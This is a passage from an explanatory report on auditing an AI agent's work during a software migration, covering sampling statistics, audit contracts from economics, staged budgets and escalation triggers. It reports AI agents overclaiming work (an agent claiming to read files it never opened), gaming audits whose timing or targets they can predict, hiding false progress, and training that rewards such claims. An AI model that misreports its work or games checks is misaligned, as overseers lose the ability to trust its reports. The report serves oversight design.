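| 2% | 149 | 299 | 14,978 |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the same reasoning to audits of whether researchers still understand the work they get from AI. If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits per quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

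Large overclaims therefore take little work to catch. Smyth and colleagues describe an OverclaimBench run in which Claude Fable 5 reported reading the full source of a billing service but had opened only 41 of its 100 files. A principal who picked five files at random and searched the transcript for them would have had a 99% chance of picking at least one that the agent never opened. Those searches would have shown that somebody had to redo the review, though they probably would not have found the four planted defects, all of which the agent missed.

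*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an audit as large as the one at the bottom right of the table makes sense. It audits the provider that runs the model rather than the agent. A provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model or bill for tokens it never generated, which would make even the company's metered spending unreliable. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, then identifies itself after each answer arrives and demands proof of how the provider computed it. In the paper's example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those, so a 95% chance of detection takes about 3,000 audits. That number doesn't depend on how many requests the provider serves, so it is practical for a service that handles billions a day, but 3,000 module checks would cost the company $45,000.

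Protecting against false alarms requires more audits. Guo, Qu and colleagues propose rejecting a provider only if at least four of a day's 3,000 audits raise an alarm. A provider that cheats at the rate in the example would reach four on only about 35% of days, although it would almost certainly do so within a month. Some kinds of cheating are much easier to detect. In their experiments, the test detected a substituted model at least 42% of the time, which would reduce the number of audits from 3,000 to 70.

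An auditor can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) tests token bills this way, and the auditor accuses the provider once a running score passes 20. An honest provider's score has at most a 5% chance of reaching that threshold, however long the audit runs.

For the migration, the company could start the score at 1 and multiply it by 2.5 for each faulty module and by 0.833 for each sound one. If each module had a 10% chance of being faulty, the score would stay level on average, because 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.833 ≈ 1. In the audit of 40 modules, the score is 0.5 after the first batch, 0.7 after the second and 3.1 after the third. It passes 20 during the fourth, and the company can then reject the idea that only a tenth of the modules are faulty.

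### Why rare errors can cost more to measure

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that better models are harder to audit. The proof concerns calibration error. With *m* checked answers and an error rate of *ε*, even the best method will typically misjudge it by an amount on the order of

(*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3),

where *L* limits how fast the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as the stated confidence changes.

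For a fixed number of checks, this quantity gets smaller as errors become rarer. Auditing a better model takes more checks only if the principal also wants a more precise answer, such as an estimate whose error is no larger than *ε* itself. The number of checks then grows in proportion to 1/*ε*². The slogan is therefore true only for a principal who wants more precision as the model improves.

The share of faulty modules is a simpler quantity than calibration error, but it behaves in a similar way. The table gives the approximate number of checks on a very large job:

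| Faulty modules | Estimate within 5 percentage points | Estimate within half the true rate | At least one faulty module found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 288 | 46 | 11 |
| 10% | 138 | 138 | 29 |
| 2% | 30 | 753 | 149 |

Each entry gives about a 95% chance of success. As faults become rarer, the first kind of estimate requires fewer audits and the other two goals require more.

The goal of the audit should depend on how much harm a fault could do. If 2% of the 240 modules are faulty, about five need repair, and whether the true number is three or seven makes little difference to an $8,000 budget. A single faulty module that could destroy customer records matters far more. Random checks are a poor way to find it, since the company would have to check 228 of the 240 modules for a 95% chance of including it. An end-state check that a program can run on every module is much better suited to finding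 it.

Wang proves that, in the worst case, no amount of self-evaluation can determine a model's calibration error without correct answers to compare it with. But confidence did predict accuracy in the paper's experiments, so an agent's doubts can still help the company decide which modules to check. Wang also calculates that the amount of verification needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, with ten steps needing 1,024 times as much as one. That bound applies to the calibration of a whole chain of reasoning under worst-case assumptions. A company that tests finished modules needs the same number of checks whether the agent took ten steps or a thousand on each one.

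### Spreading the checks and aiming them

The company drew ten modules from each batch instead of 40 from the whole list. This stratified sampling guarantees that every batch gets enough checks to reveal a large change between batches. Giving each module an independent one-in-six chance of being checked would also average ten checks per batch, but some batches might get six and others fifteen.

The problem is worse when audits are rare. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that very infrequent audits produced erratic payments to the agents and left some rounds with no audit. With six agents and an independent 5% chance of auditing each one, 74% of rounds would have no audit.

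Random sampling is as likely to check a module that formats dates as one that moves money. Risk-weighted sampling puts more checks where faults are more likely or would do more damage. Suppose 12 of the 60 modules in a batch write to the database, and the only faulty modules are six of those 12. Five random checks across the batch would miss every fault 58% of the time. Five random checks among the 12 would miss every fault less than 1% of the time.

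Aimed checks distort an estimate unless the company corrects for them. Say it checks five of the 12 database modules, of which three pass, and five of the other 48, all of which pass. Eight passes in ten suggest that 80% of the batch is sound. But the company has to weight each group by its size:

(12 × 3/5 + 48 × 5/5) / 60 = 92%.

The estimate of 80% is too low because the risky modules made up half of the sample and only a fifth of the batch.

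The company can also misjudge which modules are risky. If it never checks the 48 ordinary modules, it won't find out that the agent skipped some of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* allows auditors to follow warning signs but recommends choosing some audits at random or by stratified sampling, so that trends stay visible. In the migration, the company could keep its ten random checks per batch and add two or three targeted ones for $30 to $45.

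### Keeping the agent away from the sample

All these calculations assume that the agent cannot influence which claims the company checks. If the principal in the OverclaimBench example had asked Claude Fable 5 to suggest five files, the agent could have named five of the 41 it had touched, and the false claim would have passed.

An agent that can predict which reports will be audited can hide false ones nearly as well as an agent that chooses which are audited. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports to a regulator over 12 rounds. In one programmed strategy, the firm overstates its result by five percentage points except in rounds when it knows an audit is due. If the regulator discloses the audit dates, its audits find no discrepancy. Drawing the dates at random doesn't help if the firm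 can see the draw. The strategy stops working once the dates are both random and secret.

In another of the strategies, the firm leaves the schedule alone and supplies weaker evidence. The regulator allows for more chance variation when a report covers fewer cases. For a reported rate of 40%, the allowance is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.6 with 100, so a five-point overstatement gets through if the firm reports on only 100 cases. An agent that tested module 117 on ten invoices could benefit from the same leniency, so the company should decide how many invoices a check covers.

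A safe order of events for each batch is as follows:

1. The agent submits its report and the finished modules.
2. The company saves a copy that the agent can't change.
3. A program outside the agent's reach draws ten modules at random.
4. An engineer checks the saved copies.

If the draw came before the submission, an agent with access to the company's files might find the list and polish those ten modules.

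The company should also be careful about letting the report determine what gets audited. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models how much each part of a question had influenced their answer, then tested some of the parts by changing them. Each test rests on only a few trials, so even an honest report loses some points by chance. If the audit tests the parts that the model calls most important, the model can avoid that loss by calling nothing important, because then nothing is tested.

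Their remedy is to spend part of the audit budget without regard to the report. If a share *α* of *k* audits is spread evenly over *m* parts, and the rest follows the reported importance *p*, then part *j* gets

*αk*/*m* + (1 − *α*) × *k* × *p*ⱼ/Σ*p*

audits on average. The first term is a floor that no report can lower. In the migration, the risk comes from a rule such as "check the modules that the agent marks as doubtful", which lets an agent escape all scrutiny by never expressing doubt. With half of the ten checks drawn at random, every module in a batch of 60 would keep at least a one-in-twelve chance of a check.

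### Costly verification and random audits

Economists have studied the deterrent effect of audits for decades, starting with lenders and insurers. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a contract in which one party knows its own income and the other can learn it only if somebody pays for an audit. Without an audit, the informed party's payment can't depend on its income, because it would always report the income that required the smallest payment. If each report must either always or never trigger an audit, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, in which the borrower pays a fixed sum and is audited only if it reports being unable to pay.

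Townsend then showed that random audits can do better. Suppose a borrower earns $100 in a good year and owes $50 of it, but owes only $20 in a bad year. A borrower who falsely reports a bad year keeps $80 if nobody checks, and the contract can take everything if somebody does. With a probability *π* of an audit, honesty is at least as good as lying when

(1 − *π*) × 80 ≤ 50,

or *π* ≥ 37.5%. The lender can skip more than 60% of the audits without making lying worthwhile, and a borrower who dislikes risk would need even fewer. Mookherjee and Png (1989) extended the argument to taxes and insurance. In very general circumstances, they found, the best policy audits some reports at random and rewards people whose audited reports turn out to be true.

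Later work considers when to audit and whom. In *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, audits begin only after a taxpayer has reported a low income for a certain length of time. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, consider a principal who can audit only a fixed number of agents, all of whom want the largest allowance possible. The best policy is to audit a random selection of the reports above a cutoff. A migration is closer to this second case, because the agent benefits from reporting success.

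If the threat of an audit makes everyone honest, the principal knows that the reports are true and has no reason to pay for the audit. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, describes this problem and adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether a principal is following a random policy. If the agents expect the principal to save the money, the threat no longer works. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, suggests that tax authorities can solve this by handing the audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. The company could similarly put the $600 for audits in a separate budget and let an engineer spend it whether or not the reports look good.

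### Planning for the worst response

A principal who wants to deter false reports needs to know how often to audit each kind of report. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work this out for a principal facing many agents, such as a benefits office with many applicants. Each agent has a true type, and higher types receive larger payments. The principal commits to an audit rate for each report, and the agents learn these rates before reporting. If several patterns of reporting suit the agents equally well, the model assumes they settle on the one worst for the principal.

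An agent that falsely reports type *k* can expect

pay(*k*) − *p*ₖ × pen(*k*),

where *p*ₖ is the audit rate and pen(*k*) is the penalty. In their two-type example, half of the agents are low types entitled to 1 and half are high types entitled to 2. The penalty for falsely claiming to be a high type is 4, so lying pays if 2 − 4*p* is more than 1, which means an audit rate below 25%. At exactly 25%, low types are indifferent, and in the worst case all of them lie. The principal's payoff is then 0.25. With an audit rate slightly above 25%, everyone is honest and the payoff jumps to almost 1.875. No exact optimum exists, because any rate above 25% could be a little lower.

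The main theorem shows that, for any number of types *m*, an algorithm can find a policy as close to the best worst-case payoff as the principal likes, in time that grows only as *m*². The search is short because every type below some threshold lies, every type above it is honest, and the liars all choose whichever false report gives them the highest payoff. The algorithm therefore has to try only each pairing of a threshold with a false report. For each pair, it sets the audit rates so that the chosen false report is slightly more attractive than the others.

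Two of the model's results are useful outside it. First, more favourable reports generally need more audits. If three types are paid 1, 2 and 3, and each penalty exceeds the payment by 1.5, the principal must audit just over 29% of middle reports and 44% of top reports to prevent every lie. Second, the best policy may tolerate some lies, since audits can cost more than the lies they prevent.

If the principal has a fixed number of audits instead of paying for each one, a small number may deter nobody. In the three-type example, auditing at most 22% of the agents can't rule out an outcome in which all of them claim the top type. Das and colleagues also consider adaptive policies, which change the audit rates after seeing how many agents made each report. As long as penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments, adaptive policies have no advantage over rates fixed in advance.

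The model assumes perfect audits and so many agents that no single one affects the totals, but the company has one agent and imperfect checks. If its checks reveal only half the faults, it would have to audit twice as often to get the same deterrent. The result about adaptive policies is also not a reason to avoid extra checks in the fourth batch, because those are meant to measure the work, not to deter anyone.

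### Can audits deter an agent that nobody pays?

In all these models, the liar has something to lose. But an AI agent working on a migration receives no wages and pays no fines. Its weights usually stay the same after a false claim is discovered, and it may not know about the discovery in its next session. If the penalty is zero, no audit rate makes honesty more profitable than lying. On this view, an audit helps the company only by finding faults.

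Deterrence may still work on the provider. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes spot checks on a provider's computations and treats permanently losing trust after being caught once as a powerful deterrent. That is plausible for a business with customers to lose. A developer might also use its customers' audit results to train a later version, but that wouldn't help with the current migration.

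Deterring the agent itself could work because training may have taught it to act as if checks mattered. A late version of o3 broke its promise far less often when it believed its grader valued honesty. Five commercial models, told exactly what they would gain or lose, switched almost completely between hiding and reporting influences when Zhang and colleagues changed the audit rule. Claude Fable 5.2 took fewer forbidden shortcuts when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. None of these agents received anything of lasting value for behaving well.

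This evidence is indirect. The models in the first two cases had been taught what their graders wanted or had read an explicit list of payoffs, and a benchmark differs from an audit. An instruction such as "we will check ten random modules" is much vaguer and could make the agent more careful or have no effect.

The company could test whether announcing random checks reduces false claims. It would have the agent migrate modules in separate sessions, announce the checks in half of them, and check both halves equally often. If the announcement cut false claims from 25% to 10%, about 100 checks in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That would cost $3,000, which is too much for one migration but reasonable for a company that plans many. Adding the announcement to the instructions costs almost nothing, so the company might as well include it, provided that it does so in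 every batch. Otherwise, the pass rate from announced batches may overstate how reliable the others are. Since the effect is unknown, the company should not check fewer modules in the hope that fear of being caught will keep the agent honest.

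## Releasing the budget in instalments

A check is worth more if the company can still act on the result. Finding that a quarter of the modules are faulty saves little money once the agent has spent the whole $8,000. If the company releases each instalment of the budget only when the work meets a stated condition, it can stop and keep the unspent money.

### The value of being able to stop

At the start of the migration, the company has spent nothing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent cannot finish, however long it runs, perhaps because it can't handle the modules that write to the database. A finished migration is still worth $20,000, and a partial one is worth nothing.

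If the company commits the whole budget at once, it spends $8,000 whether or not the agent can finish. On average, the migration is worth

0.7 × $20,000 − $8,000 = $6,000.

Now suppose the company releases $2,000 and then pays $600 for a check that reveals whether the agent can finish. If it can, the company pays the other $6,000 and comes out $11,400 ahead. If it can't, the company stops and has lost $2,600. The average is

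0.7 × $11,400 − 0.3 × $2,600 = $7,200.

The company could save the $600 and simply ask the agent. Suppose a capable agent always answers "on track", and a failing one gives the same answer 80% of the time. There is then a 70% chance that the company gains $12,000, a 24% chance that it funds a failing agent to the end and loses $8,000, and a 6% chance that the agent admits failure and the company loses only $2,000. The average is

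0.7 × $12,000 − 0.24 × $8,000 − 0.06 × $2,000 = $6,360.

Asking the agent about its progress is only slightly better than committing the whole budget, because an answer of "on track" lowers the chance of failure from 30% to about 26%.

More generally, let *q* be the chance that the agent can't finish, *d* the share of failures that the check reveals, *R* the money not yet released and *k* the cost of the check. If the check never condemns a capable agent, staging adds

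*q* × *d* × *R* − *k*

to the value of the project. The table varies *q*.

| Chance that the agent can't finish | Whole budget at once | Instalments with a $600 check | Instalments on the agent's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,120 |
| 30% | $6,000 | $7,200 | $6,360 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $4,400 | $2,600 |
| 70% | −$2,000 | $1,600 | −$1,160 |

At 10%, the check barely pays for itself. At 70%, the company should not commit the whole budget up front or proceed on the agent's word, but the migration is worth attempting with a check. So staging can limit losses on projects the company would have started anyway, and can also make a project worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed.

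These figures are sensitive to false alarms. Once the company has spent $2,000, a capable agent would turn a further $6,000 into $20,000, so stopping it by mistake loses $14,000, while funding a failing agent to the end wastes only $6,000. At a 30% risk of failure, a check that wrongly stopped a capable agent slightly more than 12% of the time would cancel the gain from staging.

The calculation also assumes that the problem is visible after $2,000. Suppose instead that the 30% risk is spread evenly over the four quarters of the budget, and that a check at the end of a quarter reveals any failure so far. Checks after $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 would save $900 on average. At $600 each, they would cost about $1,670 on average, since the company skips any remaining checks once it stops the project. The company would therefore do better not to check. If checking ten modules at $15 each were enough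 to reveal the failure, the three checks would cost about $420 and staging would save money again. A company that wants many instalments therefore needs cheap checks.

### When the principal can only ask

Sometimes the principal cannot check progress and has to ask someone who may gain by lying. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) works out the best contract for this case. Green and Taylor had human contractors in mind, and cite a survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reporting, most often in estimates and status reports.

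In their model, a contractor has to find a method that works and then use it to finish the project. To keep the numbers close to the migration, suppose each stage takes ten days on average, with the same chance of success on every day of work. At $400 a day, the project should cost about $8,000, and the finished product is worth $20,000. The contractor can secretly divert the money instead of working. He then makes no progress, but each day's diverted money is worth $200 to him. The principal can see a finished product but can't tell whether the contractor has found a method. The contractor has no money of his own to forfeit, so the worst the principal can do is stop paying.

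A single fixed deadline works badly. With two days left, a contractor without a method has less than a 2% chance of finding one and finishing, but he can divert $400 for certain, so he stops looking and diverts the money. The principal would like to cut him off before then, but can only find out whether he has a method by asking him. If he will be dismissed for saying "no", he will say "yes" and divert the money until the deadline.

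The principal could pay him $400 for admitting that he has no method, which is exactly what he would gain by lying. That would be cheaper than funding two wasted days at $400 each, but it would end the project. Green and Taylor's optimal contract keeps him working:

1. Until a soft deadline, the principal pays the daily cost and asks nothing. With these numbers, the soft deadline falls on day 14.
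2. If the project is unfinished on day 14, the principal asks whether the contractor has a method.
3. If he says "yes", he gets a short hard deadline. He has 15.6 more days to finish, after which the money stops.
4. If he says "no", he goes on probation. The money continues, but on each day there is a chance of about 6% that the principal ends the project.
5. If he finds a method during probation, he says so and gets the same 15.6 days.
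6. He earns a bonus only if he finishes the project, and the bonus shrinks as he takes longer.

The length *D* of the hard deadline comes from

(*λD* + 2) × e^(−*λD*) = (*λΠ* − 2*c*) / (*λΠ* − *c*),

where *λ* is the rate of breakthroughs (0.1 a day), *Π* the value of the finished project and *c* the daily cost. The right-hand side is 0.75 here, which makes *D* 15.6 days. The rate of termination during probation is 1/*D*, so a contractor who never finds a method also lasts 15.6 days on average.

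### Why the contractor tells the truth

The hard deadline is short because of what Green and Taylor call the no-false-progress constraint, which says that a contractor without a method must not do better by claiming to have one. If he lies on day 14, he can divert $200 a day for 15.6 days, or about $3,110. The principal would like to give an honest contractor longer to finish, but each extra day would let a liar divert another $200.

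Under probation, admitting the truth is also worth $3,110 to the contractor, so he gains nothing by lying. If he works, he has a 61% chance of finding a method before the principal ends the project, and finding one is worth about $5,110 to him. The random end date also keeps him working, because his expected remaining time stays the same throughout probation. With a fixed date, he would give up as it approached.

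A contractor who has a method strictly prefers to report it. Hiding it for a day would let him divert $200, but it would also expose him to a 6% chance of losing the $5,110, an average loss of more than $300. Waiting wouldn't gain him time either, since he gets the same 15.6 days whenever he reports.

After the agent truthfully answers "yes", the chance of earning the bonus makes a day's work worth more to him than the $200 he could divert. The bonus can start at about $8,400 and fall by about $330 a day to $3,300 at the hard deadline.

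The soft deadline avoids reports that would not change the principal's decision. Early on, there is enough time for both stages, so the principal would keep paying whatever the contractor reported. By day 14, about two fifths of contractors have finished, a third have only a method, and a quarter have nothing.

If diversion were impossible, the project would be worth $12,000 to the principal. Under the optimal contract, by Green and Taylor's formulas, the principal gets about $3,260 and the contractor about $5,910. The other $2,830 is lost because the principal keeps contractors honest by sometimes cancelling projects that would have succeeded. Every project in the model is worth finishing, so each cancellation is a waste.

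Green and Taylor also find that a small cost of reporting progress, such as paperwork, can help the principal, because every contractor who lies incurs it but an honest one who finishes before the soft deadline never does. A $200 cost would let the principal add a day to the hard deadline without tempting the contractor to lie. Putting the somewhat harder stage first also helps. Keeping the contractor ignorant of his own progress does not, because the principal loses more from having less information than it saves in payments.

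### False setbacks

A contractor can also use bad news to hide idleness. An agent might report that a library was incompatible and that it must redo 60 modules. Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, study a project that needs a fixed period of work without a setback. Each setback erases all progress, and only the contractor sees it. He can invent one to explain lost time, or delay reporting a real one and divert money in the meantime.

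The principal's remedy is a time budget. Suppose the project needs ten days without a setback, and the contractor reports a setback with six days left, too few to finish. The principal then extends the remaining time to ten days with a probability of 6/10 and otherwise cancels the project. On average the contractor has 0.6 × 10 = 6 days, the same as before, so claiming a setback gains him no time. Delaying also puts at risk his bonus for finishing early.

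The same draw can happen repeatedly, so a project may run far past its schedule and still be cancelled, even though both parties followed the best available contract. An overrun alone is therefore weak evidence that someone managed the project badly.

The principal has to keep its promise to cancel, which is hard because the project is still worth finishing after a real setback, so the principal would rather extend it every time. But a contractor who expected that could divert money and report setbacks forever. Feng and colleagues also consider a principal who can't commit to the odds. The project is worth less to that principal than to one who can commit, but it still does best to grant more time at the outset, because a longer schedule makes the contractor more likely to finish before any draw is necessary.

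### Interim deadlines that the agent proposes

An agent may offer, without being asked, to report on a set date. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a two-stage project with a final deadline. The start-up running the project wants funding to last as long as possible and chooses what it will disclose, while the investor can stop paying at any time.

If the project looks promising, the start-up offers only to announce that it has finished, and may even delay the announcement. If that isn't enough to attract the investor, it also offers to disclose, at an interim deadline, whether it has completed the first stage, and it sets that deadline as late as the investor will accept. In this model, start-ups with the strongest projects offer no interim deadline, so an offer of an early milestone is not a sign of confidence.

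With the costs and success rates used above, an investor who could see the start-up's progress would instead stop about three days before the final deadline if the first stage was not complete. By then, the chance of completing both stages would no longer justify the daily cost.

Senkov assumes that fear of legal costs makes the start-up keep its promise to disclose and stops it from faking the evidence. An AI agent has no such fear, so the only advice the company should take from Senkov's model is to set the reporting dates itself.

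### Paying or stopping halfway

The principal's task is easier when it can observe the halfway point. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) compares ordinary contracts, which pay only for the final result, with contracts that pay halfway and contracts that terminate halfway.

In their example of paying partway through, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. Working hard at the start costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing a mid-term presentation, after which success is certain. A student who does nothing fails the presentation but still has a 10% chance of success. If the teacher pays only for success, the best payment is about 2.22, leaving her an average profit of about 2.53. If she pays 2 for passing the presentation and 0.1 for success, her average profit rises to about 2.66. The mid-term payment is cheaper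 because an idle student can't collect it by luck.

In their example of terminating halfway, a worker can do the job properly from the start at a cost of 8, or neglect it and try to rescue it later at a cost of 4. The rescue works 60% of the time, and success is worth 10 to the employer. Under the best ordinary contract, the worker neglects the job and then tries the rescue, and the employer makes 1.2. The employer would have to pay about 10.2 to get him to start properly, which is more than the result is worth. If the employer stops the job whenever it is going badly at the halfway point, the worker can't rely on a rescue. A payment of 8.2 is then enough to get him to start properly, and the employer makes about 1.8.

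Paying the worker at the halfway point helps when the state of the project reveals what the worker did. If that state reflects only luck, the payment adds nothing, but stopping the project can still help because the principal avoids funding one that is going badly. In the migration, the state of the finished modules reflects both the agent's work and the difficulty of the code. Zhang and Fang assume that the principal sees this state directly, so the company would have to establish it through its own checks.

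Visible progress can also remove the need for long-term promises. Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026), in *Optimal Project Management*, analyse a project whose progress both sides can see. In their basic model, a series of short contracts does as well as the best long one, and the principal gains nothing by changing the terms along the way. With verified instalments, the company could similarly decide on each payment when it fell due, without committing in advance to random cancellations.

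### Staged finance in practice

Venture capital firms have long released money in stages. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) cites a sample by Kaplan and Strömberg in which 72.8% of venture contracts staged the funding. An investor who funds a project only as far as a milestone, such as a prototype, learns something about it at a fraction of the full cost and can still stop. In Wolf's numerical examples, as in the bottom row of the table above, staging is more likely to be worthwhile when the initial chance of success is low.

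Research funders also release money in instalments. Green and Taylor quote the rules of the ALS Association, a US medical charity, which pays multi-year grants quarterly and requires satisfactory progress reports for payments after the first year. They know of no funder that cancels grants at random, but note that funders are often vague about what happens when a report is late, which may have a similar effect.

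### What carries over to an AI agent

The $7,200 calculation doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so it works equally well if the agent is honest, deceptive or indifferent to money. It requires a platform that can stop paying and a check that can distinguish capable agents from failing ones.

The results about truthful reporting hold only if the contractor values payment or continued work, understands the terms and believes that the principal will apply them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note in *Teaming Up with AI* that money can align human workers with a goal, but that an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear and depends on its training.

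In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 tasks, for 240 runs. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on verified success, but giving the agents more resources raised success on the hardest type of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. An instalment of computing power can therefore help an agent where the promise of a bonus may not. However, Su measured only whether agents succeeded, so a promised bonus might still make their reports more or less honest.

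Language models can behave like the contractors of economic theory when the payoffs are spelled out, though in a migration they are not. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game, studied by Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in which language models played both employer and worker. The employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts over relying on trust, and more deliberation brought the players closer to the theoretical prediction.

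If the agent doesn't value continued work, the company should not copy the random cancellations. In Green and Taylor's one-stage model, the best deadline grows without limit as the gain from diverting money shrinks to zero, because the deadline exists only to discourage diversion. Cancelling at random would then end good projects without deterring any diversion. In the example above, 39% of the contractors who enter probation are dismissed before they find a method.

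The provider that runs the agent does care about money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that billing by computation rewards needlessly long answers and the secret use of cheaper models. The company could instead offer the provider a fixed price for each module that passes a check. The provider would bear the cost of faulty modules and would presumably charge more to cover it. This contract would also give the provider a reason to improve the agent, which is useful because a contract can't give the agent itself such a reason.

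### Training reward in place of pay

Training can reward false claims of progress, just as it can reward false claims of completion. Suppose an agent reaches a checkpoint during training and has produced nothing that works. If it admits this, the attempt ends and it gets no reward. If it claims to be on track, it has a 15% chance of finishing after all or of getting faulty work past the grader, so training will favour the false claim.

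A developer could reverse this by letting the agent continue after it admits a problem, perhaps with more time or a better tool. If that gives the agent a 20% chance of finishing, admitting the problem earns more reward than hiding it. This is the no-false-progress constraint with reward in place of money. A developer could also keep its promises more easily than an employer, because a program can apply the same rule to millions of attempts and cancelling a practice run wastes only computing time.

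The idea is an inference from the economic models, and it has risks. An agent that learns to seek further funding may keep doing so in jobs with different rules, and an agent that values continuing has a reason to hide that it should stop. Su likewise argues that designers of incentives for long-lived agents must limit any incentive towards self-preservation.

The company doesn't know how its agent's training treated admissions of failure. It can protect itself by basing each instalment on its own check of the work rather than on the agent's report. If the agent admits that twelve modules don't work, the company can give those modules to an engineer and still fund the rest. An agent that seeks funding then gains nothing by claiming false progress, and one that doesn't care about it is no worse off.

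### What staging costs

Waiting for a check delays the work. Suppose the $600 check takes two days, and each day's delay in finishing costs the company $300. There is a 70% chance that the agent can finish, so the delay costs $420 on average and cuts the gain from staging from $1,200 to $780. The company could instead let the agent keep working during the check. If the agent spends $500 in that time, the expected waste is only $150, but the company has to count the full $500 as money at risk.

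A pause can also make the agent lose its context. When it resumes, it may have only a summary of its earlier work, or may have to reread files at full price. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report complaints from users whose agents hit a usage limit and left unfinished work that the users had already paid for. An instalment should therefore end when a group of modules is complete, with enough money left for the agent to save its work and write notes. A hard cap is still useful as a backstop.

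A badly chosen milestone can defeat the purpose of releasing the budget in instalments. The agent can easily show that all 400 modules build on the new platform, but the company still wouldn't know whether the invoices are right. The company would also learn little from the first $2,000 if the agent spent it on 100 easy modules but was weak at the database code. The first instalment should cover some of the hardest modules, along with a random sample the company can use to forecast costs.

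*Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces* (Kim, 2025) finds that a principal can monitor an agent by verifying the first part of a split project, but may lose efficiency because the split is rigid. In a migration, the agent might save money by rewriting a component that 50 modules share, but this would look like no progress for an entire instalment. *Execution vs. Training under Endogenous Deadlines* (Kim and Taylor, 2025) finds that a direct approach becomes more attractive than one with milestones as time runs short. The company should accept a different milestone if the agent proposes it in advance and the company can check it.

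Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also observe that budgets today rarely adapt as a project progresses. They describe experiments in which an agent estimated how much each part of a project would gain from more money, and an algorithm then divided the budget. This preserved more quality than letting an agent divide the money itself, especially when the budget was tight. The company could size its instalments this way, but it would have to compare the agent's estimates with results, as with any other forecast.

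The company that has already spent $4,000 would learn something from releasing another $1,000. To stay on track to finish within budget, the agent has to complete 55 sound modules with that money, about ten more than it has averaged per $1,000 so far. An end-state check could count them at little cost.

Instalments are hardest to use when the work is worthless until it is complete. Suppose the migration is worth $20,000, the company has spent the full $8,000, and the agent needs another $2,000. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%, because the earlier money is gone either way. The same may be true at $10,000 and again at $12,000, so the company could spend more than $20,000 through a series of payments that each looked sensible. It therefore needs a rule for when to stop as well as a condition for each payment.

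The company can reduce this problem by having each instalment fund work that is useful on its own. Suppose its engineers could run the new billing modules alongside the old system, and that this was worth $3,000. If the agent completed those modules with the first $2,000 and the $600 check then showed that it couldn't do the rest, the company would stop $400 ahead instead of $2,600 behind.

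## When to stop the work and call in a person

Any single payment can look worthwhile, even on a project that is sure to lose money. The company therefore needs escalation triggers, conditions set in advance that interrupt the agent or bring in a person.

A complete trigger has a signal, a threshold, a response, a person responsible and a condition for resuming. For example, when spending on one module passes $60, the platform pauses that module, and the lead billing engineer looks at it the same day. Work resumes when she approves a new plan or takes the module over. If the trigger named nobody, the alert might go to a shared inbox where everyone assumes someone else has read it. Without a condition for resuming, someone in a hurry might restart the agent.

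### What to watch for

The company could start with these five triggers and have the same engineer answer for all of them:

| Signal | Threshold | First response | Work resumes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending above plan | $60 on one module, three times the plan | Question | The log supports the agent's explanation |
| Rising cost forecast | Forecast total above $8,800 | Pause | The engineer has checked more modules and accepts a new forecast |
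| Missing report | None within an hour of a batch ending | Question, then pause | The report arrives and the work is saved |
| Report that conflicts with a record | A "finished" module whose files have not changed | Pause | The engineer knows how many other modules have the same problem |
| Irreversible next step | Any such step | Block the step | The engineer approves that particular step |

Monitoring spending would not have revealed the problem in the migration, because each batch cost $1,000, less than the planned $1,200. A spending limit catches an agent that is stuck on a module, but not one that leaves a module broken and moves on.

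The forecast is more useful if it is based on audited work. According to the batch audits, the company had $6,407 still to spend after the first batch and $4,889 after the fourth. It had spent another $3,000 and reduced the remaining bill by only $1,518. If the remaining cost rises from one batch to the next, the situation is worse, because upward revisions to the estimate exceed the savings from completed work. The forecast total also rises when the remaining cost falls by less than the company spends. Here it went from $7,407 to $7,843, $8,333 and $8,889, crossing the threshold at the fourth batch.

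When a report is missing, the agent may have crashed, or it may be working well and have forgotten to report. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ending every session that lacked a progress tag stopped a lot of good work, so the company should ask for the report once before it pauses anything.

The agent has to stop and call in a person before it takes an irreversible step. The safest way to ensure this is to withhold the access it would need. For example, an agent without the password for the old invoice database has to ask before it can delete the database.

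### From a question to termination

Asking the agent a question takes almost no effort, but the answer is another report from the agent, so the company should ask for something it can check, such as the test output for the last ten modules. Pausing the work limits further losses while someone investigates, but it causes delay and may lose some context. Terminating the work gives up the chance of a $20,000 migration, so a program shouldn't make that decision alone.

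The fourth-batch forecast justifies pausing the work but not ending it. Finishing would cost about $4,889 more, so continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 24%, ignoring the cost of further checks.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

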